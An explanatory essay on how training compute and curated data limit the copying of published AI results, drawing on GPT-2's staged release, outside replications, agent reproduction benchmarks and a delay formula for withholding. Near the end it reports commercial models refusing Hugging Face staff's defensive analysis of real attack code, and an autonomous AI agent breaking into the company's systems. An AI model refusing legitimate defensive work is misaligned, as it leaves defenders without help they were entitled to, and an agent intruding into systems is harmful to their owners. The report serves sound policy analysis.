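# Training compute and curated data as barriers to copying AI results

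## What it takes to redo a published AI result

Redoing a published AI result means building a model that performs about as well as the one a paper describes. Some experiments can be repeated in an hour on part of one chip, while others would take hundreds of chips for months. This difficulty matters for safety as well as for science. A developer who fears that criminals or hostile states will misuse a model may withhold part of it, such as the program or the finished model, but this protects people only until outsiders can rebuild the missing part.

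Free software has made the programming cheap, and AI systems that write code have made it even cheaper. Training a large model and assembling its training data can still be expensive. One could therefore argue that withholding a result protects the public roughly in proportion to the cost of retraining the model, so it does little for a small experiment and more for the most capable models of the day.

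### The inputs to a trained model

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop wants a program that drafts replies to customers' emails. Nobody could write rules for every question a customer might ask, so she uses machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by working through examples. She needs five things to build the program this way.

Redoing a published AI result takes a method, code, data and compute. The method behind most current language systems builds on the Transformer, a design for a neural network (layers of simple numerical operations) that takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Code turns the method into instructions for a computer. If a shop trains a model on its emails, for example, the code loads the emails, predicts the next word, measures the error, adjusts the network and repeats. The data are the examples, in this case years of the shop's correspondence.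 They are rarely fit for use at first, so someone has to remove the spam and duplicates and pick the replies worth imitating. The result is curated data. Compute is the arithmetic that training requires and, loosely, the machines that perform it, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for computer games.

Redoing a published AI result also takes skilled people to choose the settings, notice when training has gone wrong, and fill in what the paper leaves out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) says that a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery", so much of what the first team learned is missing from it.

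Training produces a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them after each batch of examples until the model's predictions improve. A rival that obtains a copy of the weights can use the model to draft emails the same afternoon, but one that obtains only the code must first train the model, because its weights are still random.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across a very large amount of general text. Nobody has to label this text, because the next token is the right answer. The shop's model would pick up grammar, facts and a lot about bicycles this way, but it would not reliably answer customers. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to do that. The owner might fine-tune the model, which means training it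 further on examples of the specific task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Or she might use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a reply, some procedure scores it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Falck and colleagues at a company called Inherent provide a current example of the second stage. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with 27 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 242 tasks. Each task was to recreate a figure from a machine-learning paper, and another AI model graded the attempts. The resulting agent, Faraday, uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to do its programming. On tasks from other sciences, which were not part of its training, Faraday outperformed both Codex working alone and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 60 percent of cases.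 Inherent needed tasks, a reliable grader and enough compute for the second stage, but it did not have to repeat the pretraining because the weights were free to download.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. A rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives the total for a training run:

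training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As the network makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The program then goes backward through the network to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four.

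GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion before rounding) and trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did the multiplication:

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule ignores some of the computation, chiefly part of the attention operation, by which a Transformer relates the words of a passage to one another. With GPT-3's dimensions, the missing term adds only about 1.4 percent, according to the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give. A larger omission is the experiments and false starts that came before the final run. Researchers still use the rule, partly because it makes models comparable whatever machines they were trained on. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to models of molecules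 for that reason.

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reported 39 trillion operations per second on one V100, the type of GPU that OpenAI used for GPT-3. At that speed, a single V100 would need about 255 years to perform the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, if the model fitted in its memory, which it does not. The 512-GPU cluster in the same experiments would need about eight months at the rate it sustained.

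OpenAI also trained a much smaller version, GPT-3 Small, on the same 300 billion tokens. It has 125 million parameters and took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,400 times less than GPT-3. One V100 could train it in a little over two months. The two models share a design, and a programmer can switch between them by changing a handful of settings, so almost none of the difference in compute comes from the code.

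A follower also cannot easily make up for missing compute by redesigning the network. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow together. Making a network of a given size deeper or wider hardly changed the loss, within reasonable limits. On their curve, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a loss about 12 percent higher. These results hold for one family of networks and one way of training them, and better methods can shift the curve.

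### How the programming became cheap

A little over a decade ago, programming was a large part of the work of redoing a published AI result. To adjust a model's weights, a program has to calculate how much the error would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own. These quantities are called derivatives. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) recounts that researchers who introduced a new model often worked out the formulas for them by hand, which was slow and error-prone. They also had to make the code run fast on a GPU. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues wrote in *Caffe* (2014) that replicating published results "can involve months of work by a researcher or engineer".

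Frameworks were meant to make published AI results easier to redo. They are free libraries containing the parts that every such project needs. *A Tour of TensorFlow* (2016) dates Torch to 2002, Theano to 2008 and Caffe to 2014. With Theano, a researcher wrote down the mathematics of a model, and the library derived the gradients and compiled the model for an ordinary processor or a GPU. Switching between the two took one configuration setting, according to *Theano* (2016). Caffe let users describe a network in a configuration file, and it came with trained reference models and the recipes for reproducing them. One of these models was a version of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier.

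Google released TensorFlow as open source in November 2015. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) reported that the same program could run, with little or no change, on a phone or on thousands of GPUs. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) presented one of a later generation of frameworks, in which describing a model feels much like ordinary Python programming. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), training a logistic regression, one of the simplest models, was a respectable homework problem for new doctoral students in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in 2014, and now takes fewer than ten lines of code.

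Very large models brought back some of the difficulty, because they do not fit on one chip. The weights of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, take up 3 gigabytes. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated in *ZeRO* that training it takes at least 24 gigabytes, because the program must store several more numbers for every weight. The intermediate results of each step take up additional memory. Developers have to split the training of very large models across many GPUs, and some early tools for this forced them to rewrite the model.

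Shoeybi and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, adapted an existing PyTorch model for parallel training by inserting a few communication steps, and published the code as Megatron-LM. Microsoft's library DeepSpeed, which contains the ZeRO technique, divides the numbers stored during training among the chips so that none holds a full copy. Researchers could then train models of up to 13 billion parameters without restructuring them. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) notes that DeepSpeed can also directly replace PyTorch's own tool for parallel training.

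Rajbhandari and colleagues also ran into the limit of what software can do. The full version of their method would fit a trillion-parameter model into the memory of 1,024 GPUs, at 16 gigabytes each, but they estimated that training it on a cluster of about that size could take more than a year. So they instead built a version for models of around 100 billion parameters.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have since taken over some of the work that the frameworks left to people. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tested agents on replicating 20 conference papers from scratch, and the best agent scored an average of 21 percent. By August 2026, Falck and colleagues were giving their agents 60 minutes and one-seventh of a GPU to recreate a figure from a paper. When the original experiment was too big for that, the agents ran a smaller version,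 so the test measures whether they can understand and program a method, and only sometimes whether they can match the original model. The months of work that Jia and colleagues described now take days for a method made of standard parts, and hours for small experiments.

Redoing a published result still can't be fully automated. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and grouped the papers by what had been released. When code, data and weights were all public, the best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41 percent of papers. That fell to 27 percent when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and to 15 percent when the code was missing.

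Missing code evidently still makes results harder to reproduce, although each group contains different papers and none of the four agents ran on the strongest models of the time. Compute was not the obstacle, since no paper needed more than 96 hours on one H100, a recent GPU, or under $200 at the rate the authors use. The average failed attempt stopped after using 29 percent of its allowance. People have done better with patience. In a 2019 effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

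### Why anyone holds a result back

Authors often leave out code, data or weights. Of 687 NeurIPS papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, 33 percent came with all three, 44 percent lacked the weights and 13 percent lacked the code. Most of these omissions probably have nothing to do with danger. Withholding here means declining to publish an idea, code, data or weights in order to slow the spread or misuse of a result, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in stages.

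The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He separates data hazards from idea hazards. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because someone who wants to cause harm lacks those details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb is an idea hazard, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the rest from it. By this division, a file of model weights is a data hazard, and the method section of a paper is at most an idea hazard. How dangerous the method is on its own then depends on how well prepared its readers are, and free machine-learning frameworks have prepared many of them.

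Bostrom argues that demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it and to succeed. A laboratory that announces what its model can do therefore helps others repeat the result, even if it publishes nothing else. Concealment can also backfire, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is worth pursuing. Companies also have a motive for secrecy unrelated to public safety, and Bostrom lists the loss of intellectual property to a competitor as a hazard for the firm that suffers it. He did not try to estimate how common or serious any of these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

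OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, but it described the model in detail. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) gives the number of layers, the batch sizes, the learning rates, and the sources and proportions of the training text. A competent programmer could have started from the public Megatron-LM code. Training the model was expensive enough that OpenAI chose not to repeat it, even to correct a known error. Its researchers had tried to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in their planned tests, but later found that a bug had let some through. They had the code, the text, the staff and a cluster provided by Microsoft, but decided that retraining would cost too much. Anyone reproducing GPT-3 from the paper would also have to pay for a training run, and would first have to assemble the training text.

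## Reimplementing versus retraining a model, shown on GPT-2

Writing the code for a published model and training the model are separate jobs, though people often call either one replication. Reimplementation here means writing working code for a published method without the original code. A reimplemented language model outputs gibberish until it is trained. Retraining means running the new code on suitable data and hardware until it produces a model comparable to the original. Replication means doing both to try to match a particular model.

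GPT-2 shows the difference between reimplementing a model and retraining it. OpenAI described the method in 2019 but withheld most of the rest. Several outsiders then tried to rebuild the model, with very different results.

### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages worth reading, OpenAI took links from the discussion site Reddit and kept those that had earned at least three points from other users. It called the dataset WebText.

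OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text from a trained model, and the weights of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It held back the dataset, the training code and the larger models' weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that it did so because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

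OpenAI then released the model in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. In the meantime it shared the larger versions with selected research groups and watched online forums for signs of misuse. Other groups' progress influenced the schedule. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a model that good. By 20 August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

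In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that accompanied the last stage of GPT-2's release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work. OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, so motivated people could rebuild the large one even if OpenAI withheld it. Withholding it also had less benefit by then, because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. According to OpenAI, people surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave the two models' text credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, respectively.

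### OpenGPT-2

Nobody had published a full-size GPT-2 model when OpenAI released its August version, but a group at Brown University did so before the end of the month. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could replicate many of the GPT-2 paper's results.

The Brown group started from the code for Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate fake news so that they could study how to detect it. The Brown group changed the training objective to match GPT-2's and left the hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training, mostly unchanged. This still counts as reimplementation, since they never had OpenAI's training code, but other people had done most of the programming.

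The dataset took more steps:

1. They took a public archive of Reddit posts and pulled out the links with more than three upvotes, starting from scraping code that another programmer had published.
2. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text, and removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it.
3. One free program extracted the text from each page, and another discarded anything not in English.
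4. They broke each document into overlapping runs of five words or word pieces, compared the sets, and removed documents that were too similar to others.
5. They threw out documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be of poor quality.

The Brown group published the result as OpenWebText, which isn't a copy of WebText. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, and the group tried without success to reach the GPT-2 researchers for details of the model and its evaluation. OpenAI later released a sample of WebText that contained documents as short as 40 tokens, which the group's filter would have removed.

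The training run used about $50,000 of computing at cloud prices. Google provided it for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lent its chips to researchers. Gokaslan and colleagues noted that slower hardware would have cost less.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenGPT-2's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most test sets, even though the two models were trained on different text. Keeping WebText private therefore did very little to prevent copying, because its raw material was on the open web and a short description of how it was collected was enough to build a substitute.

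Few people could have spent $50,000 on replicating GPT-2, and the Brown students did not have to because Google lent them the machines. The Brown group's conclusion that an overwhelming number of interested parties could do the same therefore seems too strong. OpenAI's monitoring also suggests that the most likely abusers could not have replicated the model. Solaiman and colleagues found that people discussing misuse on public forums showed little technical understanding of machine learning, though the researchers could not observe governments or skilled criminals as easily. But once the Brown group put its weights online, others could use the model without the skill or compute to train it. Withholding GPT-2 had depended on every group that could replicate it also holding back, and it lasted a little over six months.

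### Leahy's attempt

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had tried to replicate GPT-2 earlier that year. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the project took him around 200 hours. He had never used a Transformer before, or Google's TPUs, the chips he trained the model on. The TensorFlow Research Cloud lent him a pod, a large group of linked TPUs, for about a week. He believed it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money on building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments.

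On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. A week later he published *Addendum*, in which he reported, after help from OpenAI with the evaluation, that his model was much weaker than the original:

| Test set | GPT-2 perplexity | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
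| Penn Treebank (mostly news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He thought his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than even the smallest GPT-2. He had not noticed earlier because his evaluation was faulty. He had let test passages mix with the training text and used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. By the definitions above, he had reimplemented GPT-2 and run the training, but had not replicated the model.

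Leahy had also decided by then not to release the weights. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not convinced him, but one with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, did. He explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. This reasoning had little to do with the model's strength, and one commenter on the forum LessWrong called the gesture purely symbolic because the model did not work well. Leahy thought releasing it could still do some harm, because someone might start from his weights and save a good part of the compute. His code and instructions for building the dataset stayed public.

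### Why the results differed

Leahy and the Brown group both had working code, text gathered through Reddit, and free use of Google's hardware. Leahy blamed his training set-up and hyperparameters. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he was unsure how it had varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or used dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). He also replaced Adam, the usual procedure for updating weights, with one that needs less memory, because the model would not otherwise fit on his chips. The Brown group inherited settings that had already worked for Grover. That probably helped a lot, but neither project tested this by changing one thing at a time.

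*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of automated reproduction, defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a reader can recover only with resources beyond the paper. Some become clear from the code of related papers, which is how Grover helped at Brown. Others follow conventions that a newcomer can learn only by looking at many projects. Still others show up only when the program runs, as when an experienced researcher sees from the training log that something is wrong. Leahy's code ran without crashing, so the model's poor performance was the only sign of a problem.

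Mistakes of this kind make it hard to separate reimplementation from retraining. The wrong setting is in the code, but a programmer may have to train a model to discover it, and then train again to correct it. A less skilled team therefore needs more compute. Small trial runs can catch some errors, and outsiders could compare theirs with OpenAI's small public model. Leahy had trained a version of that model too, and his was weaker than OpenAI's. He believed that he had found the faults in his set-up and that they were easy to fix, so his inexperience looks more like a source of delay than a lasting barrier. The TPU pod was harder to replace, because an undergraduate could not have paid for one.

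### Agents that reproduce papers

Coding agents can now do much of the work that filled Leahy's 200 hours. OpenAI's PaperBench, which tests how well agents replicate papers, grades the programming separately from the results. Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' original authors to break each replication into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Each one concerns whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether its output matches the paper. Each agent received the paper, clarifications from its authors, internet access and one A10, a modest data-centre GPU. It had up to 12 hours and was not allowed to see the authors' code. The researchers then ran the agent's program on a fresh machine, and another AI model graded the outcome.

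OpenAI's o1 scored 43 percent when the grader considered only the code, and 24 percent on the full test with the same set-up. The agents' submitted programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes, so few can have done much training. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41 percent after 48 hours, while o1 scored 27 percent. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour.

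These scores are out of date. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results when given its code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark's hardest tasks rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. The maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. Rerunning existing code is easier than writing it, but an old model's score doesn't reliably predict how well a new model will do on either task.

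The largest effort so far took place in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, invited people to point their coding agents at papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and counted 266, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single agent's verdict deserves some caution.

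In the RECLAIM test, the agents' most common process failure was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 runs. Leahy had made much the same mistake. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually tested the rebuilt part against a published figure before devoting compute to it. Salunkhe and colleagues paid only about $12 per run, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the reported success rates probably understate what the best agents can do.

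Attempts are cheap partly because these tests avoid expensive training. For every paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the least costly experiment that still supported the main claim, and they excluded any above their 96-hour limit. Even so, only one of 48 runs succeeded on the papers with the largest compute allowances, perhaps because larger experiments are also more complicated. Those runs used just 6 percent of their allotted GPU time. Falck and colleagues told their AI grader to reward faithful small versions of experiments that were too big to repeat. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the company offered early participants $20 of computing credit each, enough for about ten hours on an H100 at the price Salunkhe and colleagues assume.

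The data are also easier to get. In RECLAIM, every paper that lacked code still had public datasets, whereas anyone rebuilding GPT-2 first had to reconstruct WebText. PaperBench also includes clarifications from the papers' authors, which Leahy and the Brown students did not have.

The Brown group's $50,000 run would have cost about 260 times as much as the largest experiment RECLAIM allows. GPT-2 has since become cheap to train. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) gives a figure of about $20, though that applies only to the smallest version. For models that are expensive to train today, the tests measure how well agents can write the code and run small experiments with it. None of the tests measures whether an agent could manage a training run that takes months on thousands of chips, where a wrong setting might waste millions of dollars.

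## The argument that withholding protects in proportion to training cost

Outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 within months of its announcement. GPT-3 had a very similar design, yet about two years after OpenAI trained it, nobody had published an open model of the same size and strength. In his 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane attributed the difference to scale.

He called this protection a "compute moat". When most people cannot afford to train a certain kind of model, the few developers who can have more control over how others use it. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model running on the developer's computers and receive its output. Because it kept the weights, OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut off customers who broke its rules. Those customers could have continued if a free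 copy had been available elsewhere.

Shevlane was mainly describing what developers can control once they have built an expensive model. One could go further and use training cost to decide which results to withhold in the first place. That argument has five steps:

1. A competent programmer can cheaply write working code from a published description of a method. This would be false if well-funded teams regularly failed to match published models because of something the papers left out.
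2. Retraining the model takes compute and curated data that few people have. This would be false if ordinary researchers could pay for the training run, or could easily find a sponsor, as the Brown group did.
3. The people who would misuse the model lack that compute and data, and have no way around the need for them. This would be false if they could steal the weights, download a rival's model, or train a cheap imitation on the original's outputs, which is called distillation.
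4. Withholding the weights therefore delays misuse, and the delay grows with the cost of training. This would be false if outsiders matched expensive models as quickly as cheap ones.
5. Researchers should therefore save their restraint for expensive results. This would be false if some cheap results were just as dangerous and withholding them also worked, or if withholding expensive ones mostly held back the people defending against attacks.

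The GPT-2 replications mostly support the claim that recoding is cheap, although Leahy's weak model shows that code can run and still be wrong. The claim about misusers is much harder to check, because thieves and intelligence agencies don't announce what they have. It is also probably true of some misusers and false of others. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, think that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading models within months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency, a criminal organisation or a rich competitor may be able to steal weights, distil a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A lone offender with a laptop may have none of these options.

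### How long a cost barrier lasts

A simple calculation shows what the argument implies about delay. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that copying a model costs C today, that an actor can spend B, and that the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of r every year. After t years, copying costs C divided by r to the power t. The actor can afford it once that figure has fallen to B, which gives:

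delay in years ≈ ln(C/B) / ln(r)

ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the number of times one has to divide C by r to reach B. If B is larger than C, there is no delay.

The table shows how long a group with $1 million to spend would have to wait before it could train models of different costs, at a slow and a fast rate of cost decline. Measured rates depend on the task and the method of measurement.

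| Cost of copying today | Delay if costs fall 2.5-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | none | none |
| $5 million | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| $50 million | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| $500 million | 6.8 years | 3.5 years |

The delay grows with training cost, but not in proportion to it. Each tenfold increase in cost adds the same amount of time, about 2.5 years at the slow rate and 1.3 years at the fast rate. Spending $500 million on training instead of $50 million makes the delay about 1.6 times as long.

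The wait also depends on the copier's budget. A student with $1,000 would wait the same 4.3 years for a $50,000 model as the group with $1 million would for a $50 million model, because each model costs 50 times the budget. So withholding a model as cheap as GPT-2 could still slow down individuals, though it would not slow down a well-funded organisation.

Withholding can also protect people by reducing the number of actors who can copy a model at all. In an invented example, a thousand malicious groups could spend at least $50,000, a hundred could spend $500,000, ten could spend $5 million and one could spend $50 million. The number able to copy a model straight away would then fall tenfold with every tenfold rise in its cost. If real budgets are spread out in roughly this way, "in proportion" fairly describes how many actors a cost barrier excludes, but not how long it excludes them.

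Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) generalize this calculation in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They attribute falling training costs to hardware that performs more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations to reach a given performance. These gains multiply, so if the price of an operation and the number of operations needed both halve, training costs a quarter of what it did. In their example, a large developer is the first to train a model with a new capability, then a mid-sized company does, and eventually an individual can afford to.

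Pilz and colleagues call this spread the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because the large developer can use them to train a better model for the same money. The developer may therefore always have a model that nobody else can afford to copy, while more people become able to afford copying its older models.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier (the most capable models at any time) from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The ability to help a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed capability. It stays just as dangerous when better models appear, and it gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stockpiles, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land,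 because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She concludes that the delay is best seen as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what is coming and can prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable computer systems or screening orders for synthetic DNA. On this view, a four-year delay is worth very little if nobody uses it to prepare.

### What the formula leaves out

C is the cost of copying, which can be much lower than what the first developer spent, because a copier can skip many of the failed experiments. C also assumes a competent team. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, treats money and skill as partly interchangeable. It estimates that in 2022 only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million, but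 that with about $10 million, a team of around four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done so. A group without such people would wait longer than the formula suggests.

A weak motive can also lengthen the wait. B is the amount that someone would spend on this particular model, which may be far less than they have. A gang of fraudsters with $1 million has no reason to train a model to write phishing emails if it can hire people to write them for $50,000. Some models are of no use to attackers. Withholding a $50 million model that forecasts rain would protect nobody, even though copying it might take years.

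The formula can also overstate the wait, because it holds the budget fixed and assumes that costs fall smoothly. If the group's $1 million budget doubled every year while costs fell 2.5-fold, its wait for the $50 million model would drop from 4.3 years to 2.4. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo a defence that rests on one chokepoint. A discovery that made training fifty times cheaper would cut the model's cost to $1 million and end the group's wait as soon as it became public.

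Theft and release by someone else are more serious, because neither requires the attacker to train anything. Suppose five other developers have comparable models, and each has about a one-in-ten chance of releasing its weights in any given year. On average, the first release comes after two years. The group with $1 million takes whichever it can get first, the released model or its own copy. If costs fall 2.5-fold a year, its expected wait drops from 4.3 years to about 1.8. If the original model had cost $500 million, the wait would be about 1.9 years. The extra $450 million of training therefore adds about two months to the wait, compared with two and a half years in the table.

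This calculation uses Commey's method of giving each route to a substitute a constant rate and adding the rates. It helps explain the claim in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) that efforts to control which AI systems exist and how they spread become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

High training costs indirectly help protect a withheld model, because fewer developers can afford to build a comparable one and then release it. Shevlane noted that the compute moat holds if every developer with a similar model restricts access to it, even without a monopoly. A handful of companies can agree on that more easily than a hundred can. A single developer that releases its model can still undo the protection, as happened with GPT-2.

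### What withholding changes

The value of withholding a result depends on what would have happened if it had been published. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a framework for deciding whether publishing a piece of AI research helps attackers or defenders more.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have the knowledge even if the researchers didn't disclose it, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's paper. They must also be able to understand the research and use it. For defenders, the factors are whether an adequate defence is possible and whether they can absorb the research, work out a fix and get it to the people who need it.

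A higher training cost makes it harder for attackers to produce the model themselves or to use a published method without the weights. It doesn't affect whether one attacker would pass a stolen copy to another, or whether a defence is possible.

The counterfactual test compares what each actor could do with and without publication. An intelligence agency that already has an equally good model gains nothing from publication, and neither does a vandal who could not get the model to run. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" between them, made up of people capable enough to use a publication but not to do without it. Withholding weights matters most for people who could run the model but could not pay to train it. A higher training cost puts more people in that position, which is the best reason to think the argument is at least roughly right.

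A developer deciding whether to publish can nearly always argue that someone else will publish soon, so its own restraint would change nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision, because if five developers reason this way, all five publish, even if each would have preferred that none did. They suggest asking instead what rule one would want the whole field to follow. This is sensible advice for choosing a policy, but anyone predicting how long a withheld model will stay scarce still has to consider what other developers will do.

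Withholding a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Commey compares how much a release would add to each side's abilities, given that each might find a substitute anyway. In one of his examples, a model is equally useful to both sides, but attackers have an 18 percent chance of getting a substitute within a year, while defenders have a 78 percent chance. Releasing the model would therefore add about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'. If the percentages were swapped, withholding would mainly hold back the defenders.

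That can happen if the attackers are states with their own laboratories and the defenders are hospitals and volunteer programmers. Even then, release would not necessarily be better, because petty criminals with no substitute would gain the full capability, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Commey's percentages are only illustrative.

Defenders can lose out, as an incident in July 2026 shows. An autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. By Hugging Face's account, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey notes that one incident can't establish how often such refusals happen. But the incident does show that paid access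 to a model can't always replace having the weights.

### Protection from other sources

Suppose a graduate student spends $5,000 training a model that finds flaws in almost any software, using an idea so strange that nobody else would think of it for ten years. Keeping both the idea and the weights secret would delay copying by ten years, even though the formula implies that withholding the model achieves nothing, since any criminal gang can find $5,000. The formula is correct if she publishes the idea and withholds only the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar possibility, which they call the Einstein case.

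Real ideas are rarely that hard to guess, but some have been scarcer than compute. One of Shevlane's interviewees said that compute was the scarcest input for GPT-3, whereas AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, relied more on "algorithmic secret sauce". Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold's training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly three thousand times less than GPT-3's.

Even GPT-3 had some protection of this kind. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the ability to collect the data, but seemed not to know how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. The report estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 percent interval of one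 to eighteen months. This is one researcher's judgement about something that did not happen, but it suggests that secrecy about ideas can delay the richest competitors, whom training cost barely affects.

Scarce computing power delayed the public's use of modern encryption longer than secrecy did. According to *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the American and British governments secretly developed the methods behind modern encryption only a few years before academics rediscovered them. One of those methods, RSA, became public in the late 1970s, but ordinary people did not have computers powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s. The comparison with AI training is imperfect, because the shortage kept people from running RSA, which did not have to be trained.

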